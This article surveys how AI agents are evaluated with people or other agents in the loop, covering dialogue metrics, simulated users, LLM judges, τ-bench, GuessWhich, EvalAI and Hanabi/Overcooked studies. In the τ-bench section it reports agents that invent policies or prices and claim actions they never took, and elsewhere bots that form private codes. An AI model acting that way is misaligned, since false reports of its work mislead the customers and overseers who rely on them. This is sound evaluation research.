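# Testing AI agents with people and other agents in the loop

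## Why some AI tasks are tested with a person or another agent

Researchers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. In a static benchmark, the system answers fixed inputs, and a program compares its answers with stored ones. For example, the program might compare the system's label for a photograph with one that a person assigned earlier. *EvalAI* (2019), which introduced a platform for running AI competitions, lists image classification, scene recognition and sentence parsing among the tasks that fit this pattern. Every system faces the same questions, the score takes very little work to compute, and anyone can recompute it later and get the same number.

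A test with fixed inputs works only if someone can write down the acceptable answers in advance, the next input doesn't depend on the system's last output, and the result that matters is in the output itself. Holding a conversation, playing on a team and helping someone decide can each break all three conditions. For such tasks researchers use interactive evaluation, in which the system under test acts with a person or another agent (a program that chooses its own actions), whose behaviour depends on what the system does.

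### Many acceptable answers

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of two friends planning an evening, one of whom suggests a film. The stored reply used for comparison turns the idea down and asks for something active, while the program under test agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Either reply would be acceptable, but they have no words in common, so the program's reply would get a BLEU score of 0.

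BLEU is an automatic metric, a formula that scores an output without asking a person, and it came from machine translation. It looks at every run of n consecutive words in the new text and computes P_n, the share of those runs that also occur in the stored text. It then combines the shares for run lengths from 1 up to N, usually 4:

BLEU-N = b · exp(Σ β_n log P_n)

The β_n are weights, usually equal, and b is a penalty for texts that are too short. With equal weights the exponential is a geometric mean, so without smoothing, a single P_n of zero makes the whole score zero. BLEU tracks human judgement in translation, where two good translations of a sentence tend to share many words, but two good replies to a friend may have no words in common.

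Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5. Each volunteer rated 100 replies from casual Twitter exchanges and 100 from technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers then computed rank correlations between the metrics and the human ratings, where 1 means that both put the replies in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. On Twitter, BLEU with runs of up to two, three or four words had correlations of 0.34 to 0.36, and ROUGE, a similar metric from automatic summarisation, had a correlation of 0.12. On Ubuntu, the study could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95. A year later, *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) reported even lower correlations on new data and found that word overlap could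 not correctly rank even four dialogue systems.

These results are old and come from weak chatbots, with one stored reply per conversation. Liu and colleagues expected word overlap to do better in narrow tasks where few phrasings are possible. But word overlap failed because a conversation can have many good replies, and better chatbots don't change that.

### A recorded conversation stops applying

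A second difficulty is that when a task has more than one turn, the recorded user's replies may not fit what a new system says. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant search. In the recording, a user asks for Indian food, the system asks about the price range, and the user answers that expensive would be great. A new system gets the same opening and asks which part of town the user prefers, which is just as sensible, but the next line in the recording is still "expensive". The new system then has to continue a conversation that no longer makes sense.

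Cheng and colleagues replaced the user's recorded lines with a program that played the user and reacted to each reply. One booking system's success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, and a different system ranked first, although the leading systems' scores were so close that their order may mean little.

Recordings remain popular because they give every model the same conversation. *One Battle After Another* (2025) acknowledges this advantage but argues that recordings leave out how a model's earlier replies affect the conversation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, measured that effect for current large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. In their test, a program plays a user whose requirements shift during the conversation, and the model passes or fails on its final answer. The team picked cases in which one model had passed and another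 had failed, each in its own live conversation. When they gave the failing model the user's lines from the passing model's conversation, it passed in 45.8% of cases. When they gave the passing model the user's lines from the failing model's conversation, it failed in 54.2%. These figures rose to 62.5% and 60.4% when the team also included the other model's replies. Reusing a model's own earlier conversation changed the result in at most 3.6% of cases.

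The averages hid most of this. On 200 matched cases the overall pass rate was 35.0% with replayed user lines and 36.5% live, so anyone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the recording was harmless. (The flip rates come from cases where two models had already disagreed, and would be lower over all cases.)

### The aim is a change in a person

Some AI systems are meant to change the person who uses them. A maths tutoring chatbot, for example, may state the correct answer and still teach the student nothing. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 450 tutoring conversations between crowd workers and chatbots. In 34 pairs of conversations, two people worked on the same problem with the same chatbot. In 12 of those pairs, one person submitted the right final answer and the other did not. In more than half of them, the two people's ratings of the conversation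 differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. No one could have predicted from a stored answer which person would succeed, because both had the same problem and chatbot.

Some tasks depend on a decision that only the person can make, such as which of two tickets to buy or whether to accept a settlement. A test can also measure the person's satisfaction, but this is less dependable. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. When a task has a right decision, a test that records the decision therefore gives firmer evidence than one that only asks people how they liked the help.

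### The score as an average over partners

If the result depends on who takes part, an agent has no success rate of its own, only a success rate with a given partner on a given task. Its score is an average of these:

S(a) = Σ_t Σ_p w(t) · m(p) · s(a, t, p)

where s(a, t, p) is the average result of agent a on task t with partner p, w(t) is the weight of the task, and m(p) is the share of partners of that kind. The weights w sum to 1, and so do the shares m. A static benchmark has no p in it at all.

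The share of each kind of customer can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose two booking agents each serve two kinds of customer. A forthcoming customer gives every detail in the first message, and a terse one answers only what the agent asks. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Success with forthcoming customers | Success with terse customers | Average, 80% forthcoming | Average, 30% forthcoming |
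|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |
| Agent B | 75% | 65% | 73% | 68% |

Agent A leads by seven points when most customers are forthcoming, and agent B leads by thirteen when most are terse. They tie when 62.5% of customers are forthcoming. Each average is correct for its own mix of customers. Changing the mix can reverse the order only if each agent is better with a different kind of customer. A test with a single kind of partner sets that partner's share to 100%, often without anyone having chosen this. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) reports a real case in which training that improved a bot's results with a bot partner brought no significant gain with people.

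### Partners, judges and their substitutes

People can serve as partners or judges in a test. A partner takes part in the task with the system under test, and so affects what the system does next. A judge rates a result, whether or not they helped produce it. One person can do both, like a customer who fills in a survey after a call, but the roles are often separate. A generated image, for example, needs only a judge. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noted that human evaluation of dialogue typically meant that people rated a machine's lines without joining the conversation. Such a judge can read a confusing answer and move on, whereas a partner would have to act on it.

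People cost money and time in either role, and researchers have built substitutes for both.

| Substitute | Stands in for | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Partner | Copies of the agent, or agents trained alongside it |
| Simulated user | Partner | A program, today usually an LLM, that plays the human user |
| Human proxy agent | Partner | An agent trained on records of human play |
| Automatic metric | Judge | A formula or program that scores an output, such as BLEU for text |
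| LLM judge | Judge | An LLM prompted to rate outputs or conversations |

A single LLM often serves as both the agent's partner and its judge, producing the user's turns and then evaluating the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a simulator can resemble people in one role and differ from them in the other. A simulated partner has to lead to the same successes and failures as people would, and a simulated judge has to give the ratings that people would give, so each role needs separate evidence.

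### How far LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges have largely replaced BLEU because they can recognise a good reply that shares no words with a stored one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research in which strong judges matched human preferences in over 80% of cases on general chat tasks. However, in pairwise comparisons, where a judge picks the better of two outputs, the order of the outputs could sway the verdict. Judges also favoured text they had generated themselves. One pair of small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of people.

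An AI judge's rate of agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts checked whether AI-written software met its requirements, and each pair of experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the verdicts. The experts then debated their verdicts and reached a consensus. An LLM judge matched that consensus about 70% of the time, while an agent judge that gathered evidence step by step matched it about 90% of the time.

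Several recent results are good by this standard. They mostly use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on items where human raters agreed closely (a kappa of 0.80), and placed 27 of the judges in its top tier for agreement with people. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) involved a harder judgement, grading conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Experts reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 with each other after several rounds of practice, and the LLM agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

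User satisfaction is even harder to judge. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human annotators compared 175 pairs of dialogues and said which system the user would find more satisfying. LLM judges agreed with the annotators in 59.0% of ratings, while the annotators agreed with each other in only 47.4%. Part of the disagreement came from ties. The annotators called a tie in 22% of ratings, while one LLM judge did so in 7.4% of pairs and the other in 0.6%. The study shows that LLM judges can match the guesses of people who read the dialogues, but it doesn't show whether the users themselves were satisfied.

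*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) casts the most doubt on LLM judges. It compared how judges and people scored answers in Indian languages. On a rubric with verifiable constraints, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between one person and another (0.474). On two more subjective rubrics, that share fell to 58% for language quality and 66% for made-up content. The judges agreed with each other on those two rubrics about as well as the people did, so they shared a standard that differed from the human one.

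A common remedy for errors by LLM judges is to average several judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched people's judgments better than one large judge did. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their panels moved towards what the judges had in common, but no closer to people's judgments. These findings are compatible because averaging removes errors peculiar to one judge but keeps those that all the judges share. A panel therefore helps only to the extent that its judges' errors are not shared, and researchers cannot tell from agreement within the panel whether they are.

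Mukherjee and colleagues also found that judges agree more closely with an average of three raters than with a single rater, because the average is less noisy. When they measured their judges against such an average, the correlation on the verifiable rubric rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human level, though the judges had not changed. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports that its LLM judge agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. But it compared the judge with the consensus of three raters and each rater with other single raters, so its claim of parity is probably somewhat too generous.

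Agreement also depends on which quality is being judged, even within one study. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and LLM judges rated 300 samples of model behaviour. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 for how guarded a reply was and 0.14 for how deferential it was. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement substantially, which suggests that a judge is more trustworthy on a model's average behaviour than on a single reply. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge with tools named the same overall winner as human experts in 39 of 40 comparisons, but matched them on the quality of the plans only half the time. The first result slightly overstates the judge's ability, because the experts preferred the same system in about four judgements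 out of five, and a judge that always named that system would also have done well.

Judges also rate an agent differently from people who worked with it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people talk to a customer-service agent and then rate it. The LLM judge that the researchers examined most closely, which had not talked to the agent itself, rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the people did, by 55% of the rating scale. It was slightly stricter than the people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who relied on this judge would overestimate how human-like the agent seemed to the people using it.

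### When the task leaves a checkable end state

Many interactive tasks may not need a judge. For example, a program can check a database to see whether a conversation with a booking agent led to a booking. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, uses this kind of check. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run succeeds if the final database is identical to the single stored outcome and the agent's messages contain the required pieces of text.

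Much of the objection is right. A match is strong evidence that the agent left the records as the task's designer intended. The check produces the same result every time for the same run, and the agent's fluency doesn't affect it. It is better than a human opinion for establishing that an agent changes the right booking to the right dates.

A successful result does not show that the agent worked properly along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checked τ-bench runs that had counted as successes for broken rules, invented policies or prices, ignored requests, and actions that the agent reported but never took. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. When successes with violations were excluded, Mistral-Large-3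 scored 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 27%. An LLM judge found the violations, and the researchers reviewed all 131 cases from the airline tasks by hand, confirming about 94% of them. One limitation is that their count treats a small misstatement as severely as a forbidden refund.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, compares the final database with a stored one and adds checks for requirements that the database cannot show. One possible failure it lists is disclosing a partner's confidential information, which can happen even when every booking record is correct.

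Whether the database matches the expected result also doesn't establish whether the customer got what they wanted. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked the people who had played the customers whether each run had succeeded. These people judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the τ-bench check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arises because the check accepts only one stored outcome, so it fails other valid solutions. Some may arise because the people were playing a role and had no reason to object to a refund that company policy forbade. A company that cares about both the database result and the customer's view has to collect evidence on each.

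An end-state check replaces the judge, but someone still has to play the customer, and the final state of the database depends on what that customer said, left out or misunderstood. If the customer is simulated, the check measures success only with that simulated user, however exactly it compares the records.

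## An image-guessing game played with bots and with people

GuessWhich is an early test of whether success with a bot partner predicts success with people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built the game in 2017 to test a bot that answers questions about pictures, and that might, for example, describe a photograph to someone who cannot see it. A player questions the bot about a hidden picture, then tries to pick that picture out of a set. In an earlier experiment, the bot had been paired with another bot, and training had clearly improved the pair's scores. GuessWhich tested whether people would benefit from that training too.

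### Two bots trained on each other

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) ran the earlier experiment, in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One bot, the answerer, sees a picture, while another, the questioner, gets only a one-sentence caption. In each of ten rounds, the questioner asks a question in English, the answerer replies, and the questioner revises its guess about the picture. The guess is a list of numbers like those an image-recognition network computes from a photograph, with similar photographs getting similar numbers. A program then ranks a large collection of pictures by how closely their numbers match the guess, and the bots do better the higher the true picture ranks.

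The bots first learned by imitation. Their material was VisDial, a collection of conversations in which one crowd worker asked another about a picture. The questioner learned to produce the next human question and the answerer the next human answer. After that the two bots practised on each other (self-play), and a program made exchanges more likely if they had earned a reward. The reward for round t was

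r_t = d(ŷ_{t−1}, y) − d(ŷ_t, y)

where y is the true picture's list of numbers, ŷ_t is the questioner's guess after round t, and d is the distance between two lists. The reward is positive when the exchange brought the guess closer. Summed over all T rounds, the middle terms cancel and leave d(ŷ_0, y) − d(ŷ_T, y), which is the whole improvement due to the conversation. Both bots receive the same reward. The researchers phased it in gradually, applying it to the last round only, then to the last two, and so on, because one bad question could otherwise derail the rest of a conversation.

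This reward depends only on whether an answer improves this particular questioner's guess, not on whether the answer is true or a person would understand it. In a toy version of the game, the bots had 64 artificial images and symbols that had no meaning at the start. When the answerer had at least 64 symbols available, it learned to ignore the questions and send a single symbol that stood for the whole image. A human partner would not have known what the symbol meant. With real photographs, Das and colleagues relied on the imitation stage to keep the bots speaking English, and they expected that a person could then take the place of either bot.

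Self-play seemed to work. Chattopadhyay and colleagues summarise the result as the true picture's rank improving from about 1,000th to about 500th in a collection of about 10,000. Sample conversations in the supplement by Das and colleagues suggest one reason. After imitation alone, the questioner often repeated itself, and in one game it asked about the colour of a skateboarder's shoes five times in a row. After self-play it repeated itself less, and the answers were more detailed.

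People could follow the new conversations, too. Das and colleagues showed volunteers a finished conversation and 16 pictures and asked them to guess which picture the bots had been discussing. The true picture's average rank in their guesses was 3.70 when the bots had only imitated people and 2.73 when they had also trained through self-play. But the volunteers only read the conversations and didn't question the bots themselves.

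### How a game of GuessWhich works

In GuessWhich, a person takes over the questioner's part, and the answering bot goes by the name of ALICE. A game runs as follows.

1. ALICE receives the secret picture. ALICE and the player both receive a caption, which a captioning program has written.
2. The player sees a pool of similar pictures and picks the likeliest one from the caption alone.
3. The player types a question, ALICE answers, and the player picks again. This happens nine times.
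4. The player then clicks on one picture after another, learning each time whether the choice was right, until the secret picture turns up.

Each game's result is the number of clicks the player needs to find the picture in the last step. A player who finds it after four wrong guesses has ranked it fifth. The mean rank is the average over games, and lower is better.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues built the pools from a large photograph collection that covers 80 categories of object. For each category, they chose the picture closest to the category's average as a candidate secret. They then added lookalikes at three distances from each candidate, near to far. They kept ten pools that they judged to be of medium difficulty, because a game that is too easy or too hard would not show which bots are better. None of the pictures came from the part of the collection used to train the bots.

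The experiment used two versions of ALICE. The imitation version had learned only from human conversations. The self-play version began with the same training and then practiced with the questioning bot.

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Each task consisted of ten games, one for each pool, all with the same version of ALICE. The researchers kept the tasks open until 28 players had finished with each version, for a total of 560 games. Nobody could take the task twice, so about 56 people took part. Each earned $5, or roughly $10 an hour, plus up to $1 for correct picks during the conversations and up to $2 for a good final rank. The final rank carried the larger bonus because the goal of the game was to find the picture at the end.

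Of the people who started the task, 76.7% finished it, which implies that about 17 gave up. The researchers discarded the unfinished games. If one version drove away more frustrated players than the other, discarding their games could hide part of a difference between the versions. The paper gives only the overall completion rate, not the rate for each version.

### The results with each kind of questioner

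The researchers also had both versions of ALICE play on the same pools with the two questioning bots, one from before self-play and one from after. The table gives the mean rank for every pairing.

| Questioner | Imitation ALICE | Self-play ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Self-play bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People needed 6.86 guesses with the imitation version and 7.19 with the self-play version (95% margins of 0.53 and 0.55), so the version with more training did slightly worse. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups of results by their order, gave p = 0.44. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 44% of such experiments.

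A second measure, the mean of 1/rank, gives more weight to the difference between first and second place than to the difference between 19th and 20th. It was 0.27 for the imitation version and 0.25 for the self-play version (higher is better). These figures are from the paper's table, but in its text the self-play version has the better figure. After their games, the players rated ALICE from 1 to 5 for accuracy, consistency, detail, fluency, understanding of the picture, and understanding of their questions. None of the six ratings differed significantly between the versions.

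Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that progress in games between bots does not seem to predict progress in games with people. They added that the two averages moved closer together as they collected more games.

### Which of the two bots had improved

That conclusion needs a closer look, because the gain between bots was measured for a pair in which both bots had changed. On the GuessWhich pools, the pair trained only to imitate people needed 5.6 guesses, and the pair also trained with self-play needed 4.7. Replacing only the first pair's answerer, ALICE, with the self-play version lowered the figure to 5.3. Replacing only the questioner lowered it to 4.7, the same as replacing both. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also noted that ALICE's version did not seem to affect the bot teams' scores.

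So on these pools, nearly all of the gain comes from the questioner, which is the bot that the human players replaced. Because the test removed that bot, its finding of no improvement is weak evidence about whether improvements carry over to people. It would be more informative to have people answer questions from the two questioning bots, which the authors proposed as future work.

The earlier results fit this reading fairly well. The volunteers who guessed better after the bots' self-play were reading conversations in which the better questioner had asked the questions. Das and colleagues also tested both answerers on questions written by people. Each answerer ranked 100 candidate replies to a question, and the actual human reply ranked 21.83rd on average with the imitation version and 21.54th with the self-play version. By that measure, self-play barely changed how the answerer handled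 human questions. But the measure rewards similarity to one human reply, so it would miss an answer that was better but different.

The supplement by Das and colleagues has examples of how the answerer could get worse. One picture showed a cat on a kitchen counter, and a person asked what else was there. The human answer included a knife block and some recipe binders. The imitation version replied that there was nothing else, while the self-play version listed a toilet three times and then toilet paper. The self-play version's answers were more informative overall but sometimes wrong.

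However, in the original test, which used a much larger collection of pictures, the answerer's training did contribute something. Das and colleagues also tried training one bot through self-play while keeping the other fixed, and found that training both worked best. The answerer may have learned to suit that questioner, which would not help a person.

### How little the questioner used the answers

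Another experiment casts doubt on whether the score between bots measured conversation at all. In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the imitation pair and then damaged one part of the game at a time. They scored the pair by percentile, where 100 means the bots ranked the true picture first and 50 is the score expected from random guessing.

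| What the researchers replaced with noise | Score after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.6 |
| The picture that the answerer sees | 92.2 |
| Every word of the answers | 91.7 |
| Every word of the questions | 89.6 |
| The words of the caption | 52.5 |

The pair succeeded because the questioner could guess the image well from its caption. The questioner did almost as well when every answer was gibberish, and swapping "yes" and "no" in the answers changed the score by less than 0.3 points. Without the caption's real words, however, the score fell nearly to chance. With the captions and answers unaltered, the score was 93.1 after the first round and 92.6 after the tenth, so the nine further rounds of conversation did not help.

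Mironenco and colleagues did not test bots that had been through self-play, and those bots may have used the answers more. They also used 40,000 varied pictures, where a caption rules out far more candidates than it would among similar pictures. Their finding could still explain why ALICE's version had only a small effect on the imitation questioner, since a questioner that hardly uses the answers has little to gain from a better answerer.

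Every bot team in GuessWhich needed 1.3 to 2.5 fewer guesses than either human team. This may be partly because a bot that pays little attention to its partner's answers is largely safe from its partner's mistakes. People read the answers and acted on them, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw games in which a single wrong answer, or a faulty caption, misled the player. Any of the bot pairings would have given too optimistic a forecast of how well people would do with ALICE. This is stronger evidence against testing only with bots than the comparison between the two versions, because the gap is larger and appears in every pairing.

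### What a difference of 0.33 guesses can show

A non-significant result does not prove that the two versions are equal. Combining the two margins gives a rough 95% range for the difference, from the self-play version being 0.4 guesses better to 1.1 guesses worse. The true range is probably wider, because ten games played by one person are not independent results.

The self-play ALICE had gained 0.3 guesses with the imitation questioner, and 0.3 lies inside that range, so the experiment cannot rule out an equal gain with people. A gain of 0.9 guesses with people, which was the difference between the two bot pairs, is unlikely. Determining whether a difference as small as 0.3 is real would take many more than 56 players.

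The game also left little room for a difference between the two answerers. Players did only about 25% better than someone clicking at random, who would have needed a little over nine guesses. The caption and the nine answers together saved a player two or three guesses. A better answerer could improve only the answers' contribution, which may have been small with a bot as unreliable as ALICE. Two much stronger answerers, or pools that people could solve more often, might have given a clearer result with the same number of players.

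Still, the study found no sign that the answerer had become more useful to people, which a developer could reasonably have inferred from the jump from 1,000th place to 500th in the earlier experiment.

### Players who learn the bot's habits

One problem with testing with people, which a test between fixed bots doesn't have, is that players change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became better at predicting an AI system's responses as they grew familiar with it. They suggest that some GuessWhich players had similarly found out what ALICE was good at. Most of the players' questions were yes-or-no questions, and the next most common were about colour and number. Other players typed single words such as "people", which saved effort and did not seem to make ALICE perform any worse.

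On Mechanical Turk, a small share of workers usually does most of the work, so each person could play only ten games. Without this limit, a few veterans could have played hundreds, and the version of ALICE that happened to be paired with more of them would have looked better than it was. The limit made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that the size of the study depended on how many different people could be found.

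Ten games take about half an hour, so the GuessWhich score only measures how well newcomers do with ALICE. Someone who relied on such a bot every day to describe photographs would learn which answers to trust. A version that is confusing at first but makes consistent mistakes might serve that person better than its score suggests.

The bonus gave players a reason to try hard, but it depended on ALICE as well as on them. ALICE's wrong answers became part of the conversation on which it based its later answers, so one mistake could lead to more, and a careful player could lose money through no fault of their own. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore put most of the pay into the fixed $5 and limited the bonus to $3.

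### EvalAI and the attempt to share the work

GuessWhich also needed a good deal of engineering. The researchers had to run both bots on a server with a graphics processor, queue the workers, connect each one to a bot, and deliver every answer within the time a person is willing to wait. They published their code, and in 2019 several of them helped write *EvalAI*, which proposed to offer such connections as a service.

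The paper argued that every research group had to solve the same financial and technical problems alone. As a result, few groups tested their systems with people, and those that did used such different set-ups that nobody could compare the results. EvalAI already ran competitions on static benchmarks. If it could also connect submitted agents with paid workers, every team's agent in a competition would be tested with the same instructions, the same kind of worker and the same rating form. Of the six other platforms the paper compared with EvalAI, only ParlAI offered human evaluation, and ParlAI handled only dialogue.

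A team would submit its agent as a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. EvalAI would then post a task on Mechanical Turk and connect the worker who accepted it to the running agent. It would also store the conversation and the worker's rating, approve or reject the work, and update the public ranking.

- **Instructions.** Workers arrive without knowing their role, and each competition needs something different from them. Organisers therefore wrote their own instruction pages, which EvalAI displayed.
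- **Worker pools.** Organisers could supply lists of approved and blocked workers, and could set a qualification test.
- **Broken connections.** Workers sometimes lose their connection or close the task halfway. EvalAI kept a record of each conversation so that a worker could return to the same agent after a short break, and it ran abandoned tasks again.

The second of these is hard to reconcile with the lesson of GuessWhich. A list of approved workers keeps out careless ones, but it also brings back the same people, who grow familiar with the agents. An organiser who wanted both reliable and inexperienced players would have to keep replacing the people on the list.

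EvalAI demonstrated the service at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in 2018. Workers talked with agents that answered questions about pictures, and rated the replies for qualities such as correctness, fluency and consistency. After ten rounds, the rating immediately appeared on the leaderboard. This score was the opinion of the people who had talked with the agent, whereas GuessWhich counted how many guesses a player needed, which is harder for a fluent but mistaken agent to influence. EvalAI reports no scores from the demonstration, so it offers no evidence that a second group of workers would have ranked the agents in the same order.

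EvalAI is still in use, but its human evaluation feature is now hardly documented. Roboflow's *Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge at CVPR 2026* used an EvalAI ranking from February to May 2026. CloudCV's *EvalAI Documentation* (2025), the manual from the group behind the platform, still opens by naming evaluation with a human in the loop as a purpose. But neither its feature list nor the one on the *EvalAI* project page includes human evaluation, and the manual's guide for organisers gives no instructions for it. The manual also lists submissions of Docker images and code as deprecated, meaning that users should no longer rely on them, and the live pairing of 2019 depended on such submissions. CloudCV gives no reason for the change.

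Ratings of finished outputs are easier to share. VentureBeat's *Allen Institute launches GENIE, a leaderboard for human-in-the-loop language model benchmarking* describes a service that sent texts written by competing models to Mechanical Turk, where people rated them under fixed guidelines. The models did not have to be running while the raters worked, and a rater could leave halfway without interrupting anything.

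An organiser could probably still run a live test through EvalAI, which lets competitions do their scoring on outside machines. But the organiser would have to recruit workers, connect them to the agents and deal with dropped connections, all of which EvalAI had offered to do.

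## Cooperative games with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can develop a code that nobody else knows. In the toy version of the picture-guessing game that preceded GuessWhich, the answering bot learned to send one meaningless symbol for each image. Cooperative games make this problem easy to measure because they have a score and a new partner can join at any time. Most of the research uses the card game Hanabi or the video game Overcooked.

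### A hint that only a trained partner can read

A Hanabi team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack earns a point, so the best possible score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. No other communication is allowed. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives.

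*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes Hanabi agents that had learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Suppose a player holds a red 4, which does not fit on any stack yet, and has just drawn a blue 1, which does. If the partner hints "red", a player trained with those agents would ignore the red 4, play the blue 1 and score a point. A human player would probably think that the red card matters, and might play it and lose a life.

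In Hanabi, as in the picture game, self-play rewards a code whether or not a person could understand it. The hint "red" can mean "play your newest card" or "discard your oldest", and either meaning works as long as both agents use it. Another training run can produce a different code, so agents trained by the same program in separate runs may not understand each other. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, teams that combined learned agents from separate runs scored only slightly above zero.

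In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected published scores for two-player games. These are four of the learned agents.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With agents it had not trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
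| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The original studies used different conditions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the third row shows a large one. With the extra task of predicting which of its own cards were playable, that agent scored nearly as well with unfamiliar agents as with itself, but less than half as much with people.

Other-Play tries to prevent private codes by training agents to play the same way whatever the colours are called. This rules out a code in which red means one thing and yellow another. However, Siu and colleagues point out that some Other-Play agents use any colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. Renaming the colours does not expose this rule because it treats them all alike.

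### Overcooked with a model of human play and with people

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both players can see everything, so the hard part is dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked with five kitchens and recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each. They split the recordings in two and trained a program on each half to imitate the players. They used one imitation as a training partner for a new agent and the other as a substitute for a human partner in testing. They compared the new agent with agents that had trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

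The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. With the proxy, they struggled to match a program that just imitated people, while the agent that had trained with an imitation of people did much better. Part of the drop came from the proxy being a weaker cook than a self-play agent, but an agent trained with the proxy itself scored much higher with that same partner.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play), but smaller than with the proxy.

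Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage shrank because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agents kept taking a particular route to the delivery counter even when someone stood in the way. People worked this out and moved aside, which the proxy could not learn to do. The proxy therefore made the self-play agents look worse than they were with people. In GuessWhich, the bot partners had instead made the answering bot look too good, so a developer can't correct scores from simulated partners by always lowering them.

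The proxies also varied in quality. In three kitchens most did about as well as an average person, but in the other two they did much worse. The researchers had discarded recordings in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, so the proxies had no examples of very poor teamwork to learn from. The proxies also tended to get stuck, for instance by walking into each other forever, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

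Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result, that training with an erratic partner may simply prepare an agent for more situations, whether or not that partner resembles a person. They proposed testing whether variety alone would help by training one agent in many different kitchens, and later researchers did so.

### Scores and preferences

A team's score doesn't show whether the person would want to play with the agent again. Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. The players didn't know which agent was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but the study could have missed a real difference because it had few players and their scores varied so much.

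Players' preferences were much clearer, favouring SmartBot on all seven questions, such as which agent they preferred, trusted or understood. Experienced players rated Other-Play lower than novices did. The three players who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all then gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

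Players complained that Other-Play ignored their hints. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Players showed no clear preference when asked about mental effort, but their comments suggest that playing with Other-Play often took little effort because people had stopped trying to cooperate with it. A low-effort rating alone could therefore have been mistaken for a good result.

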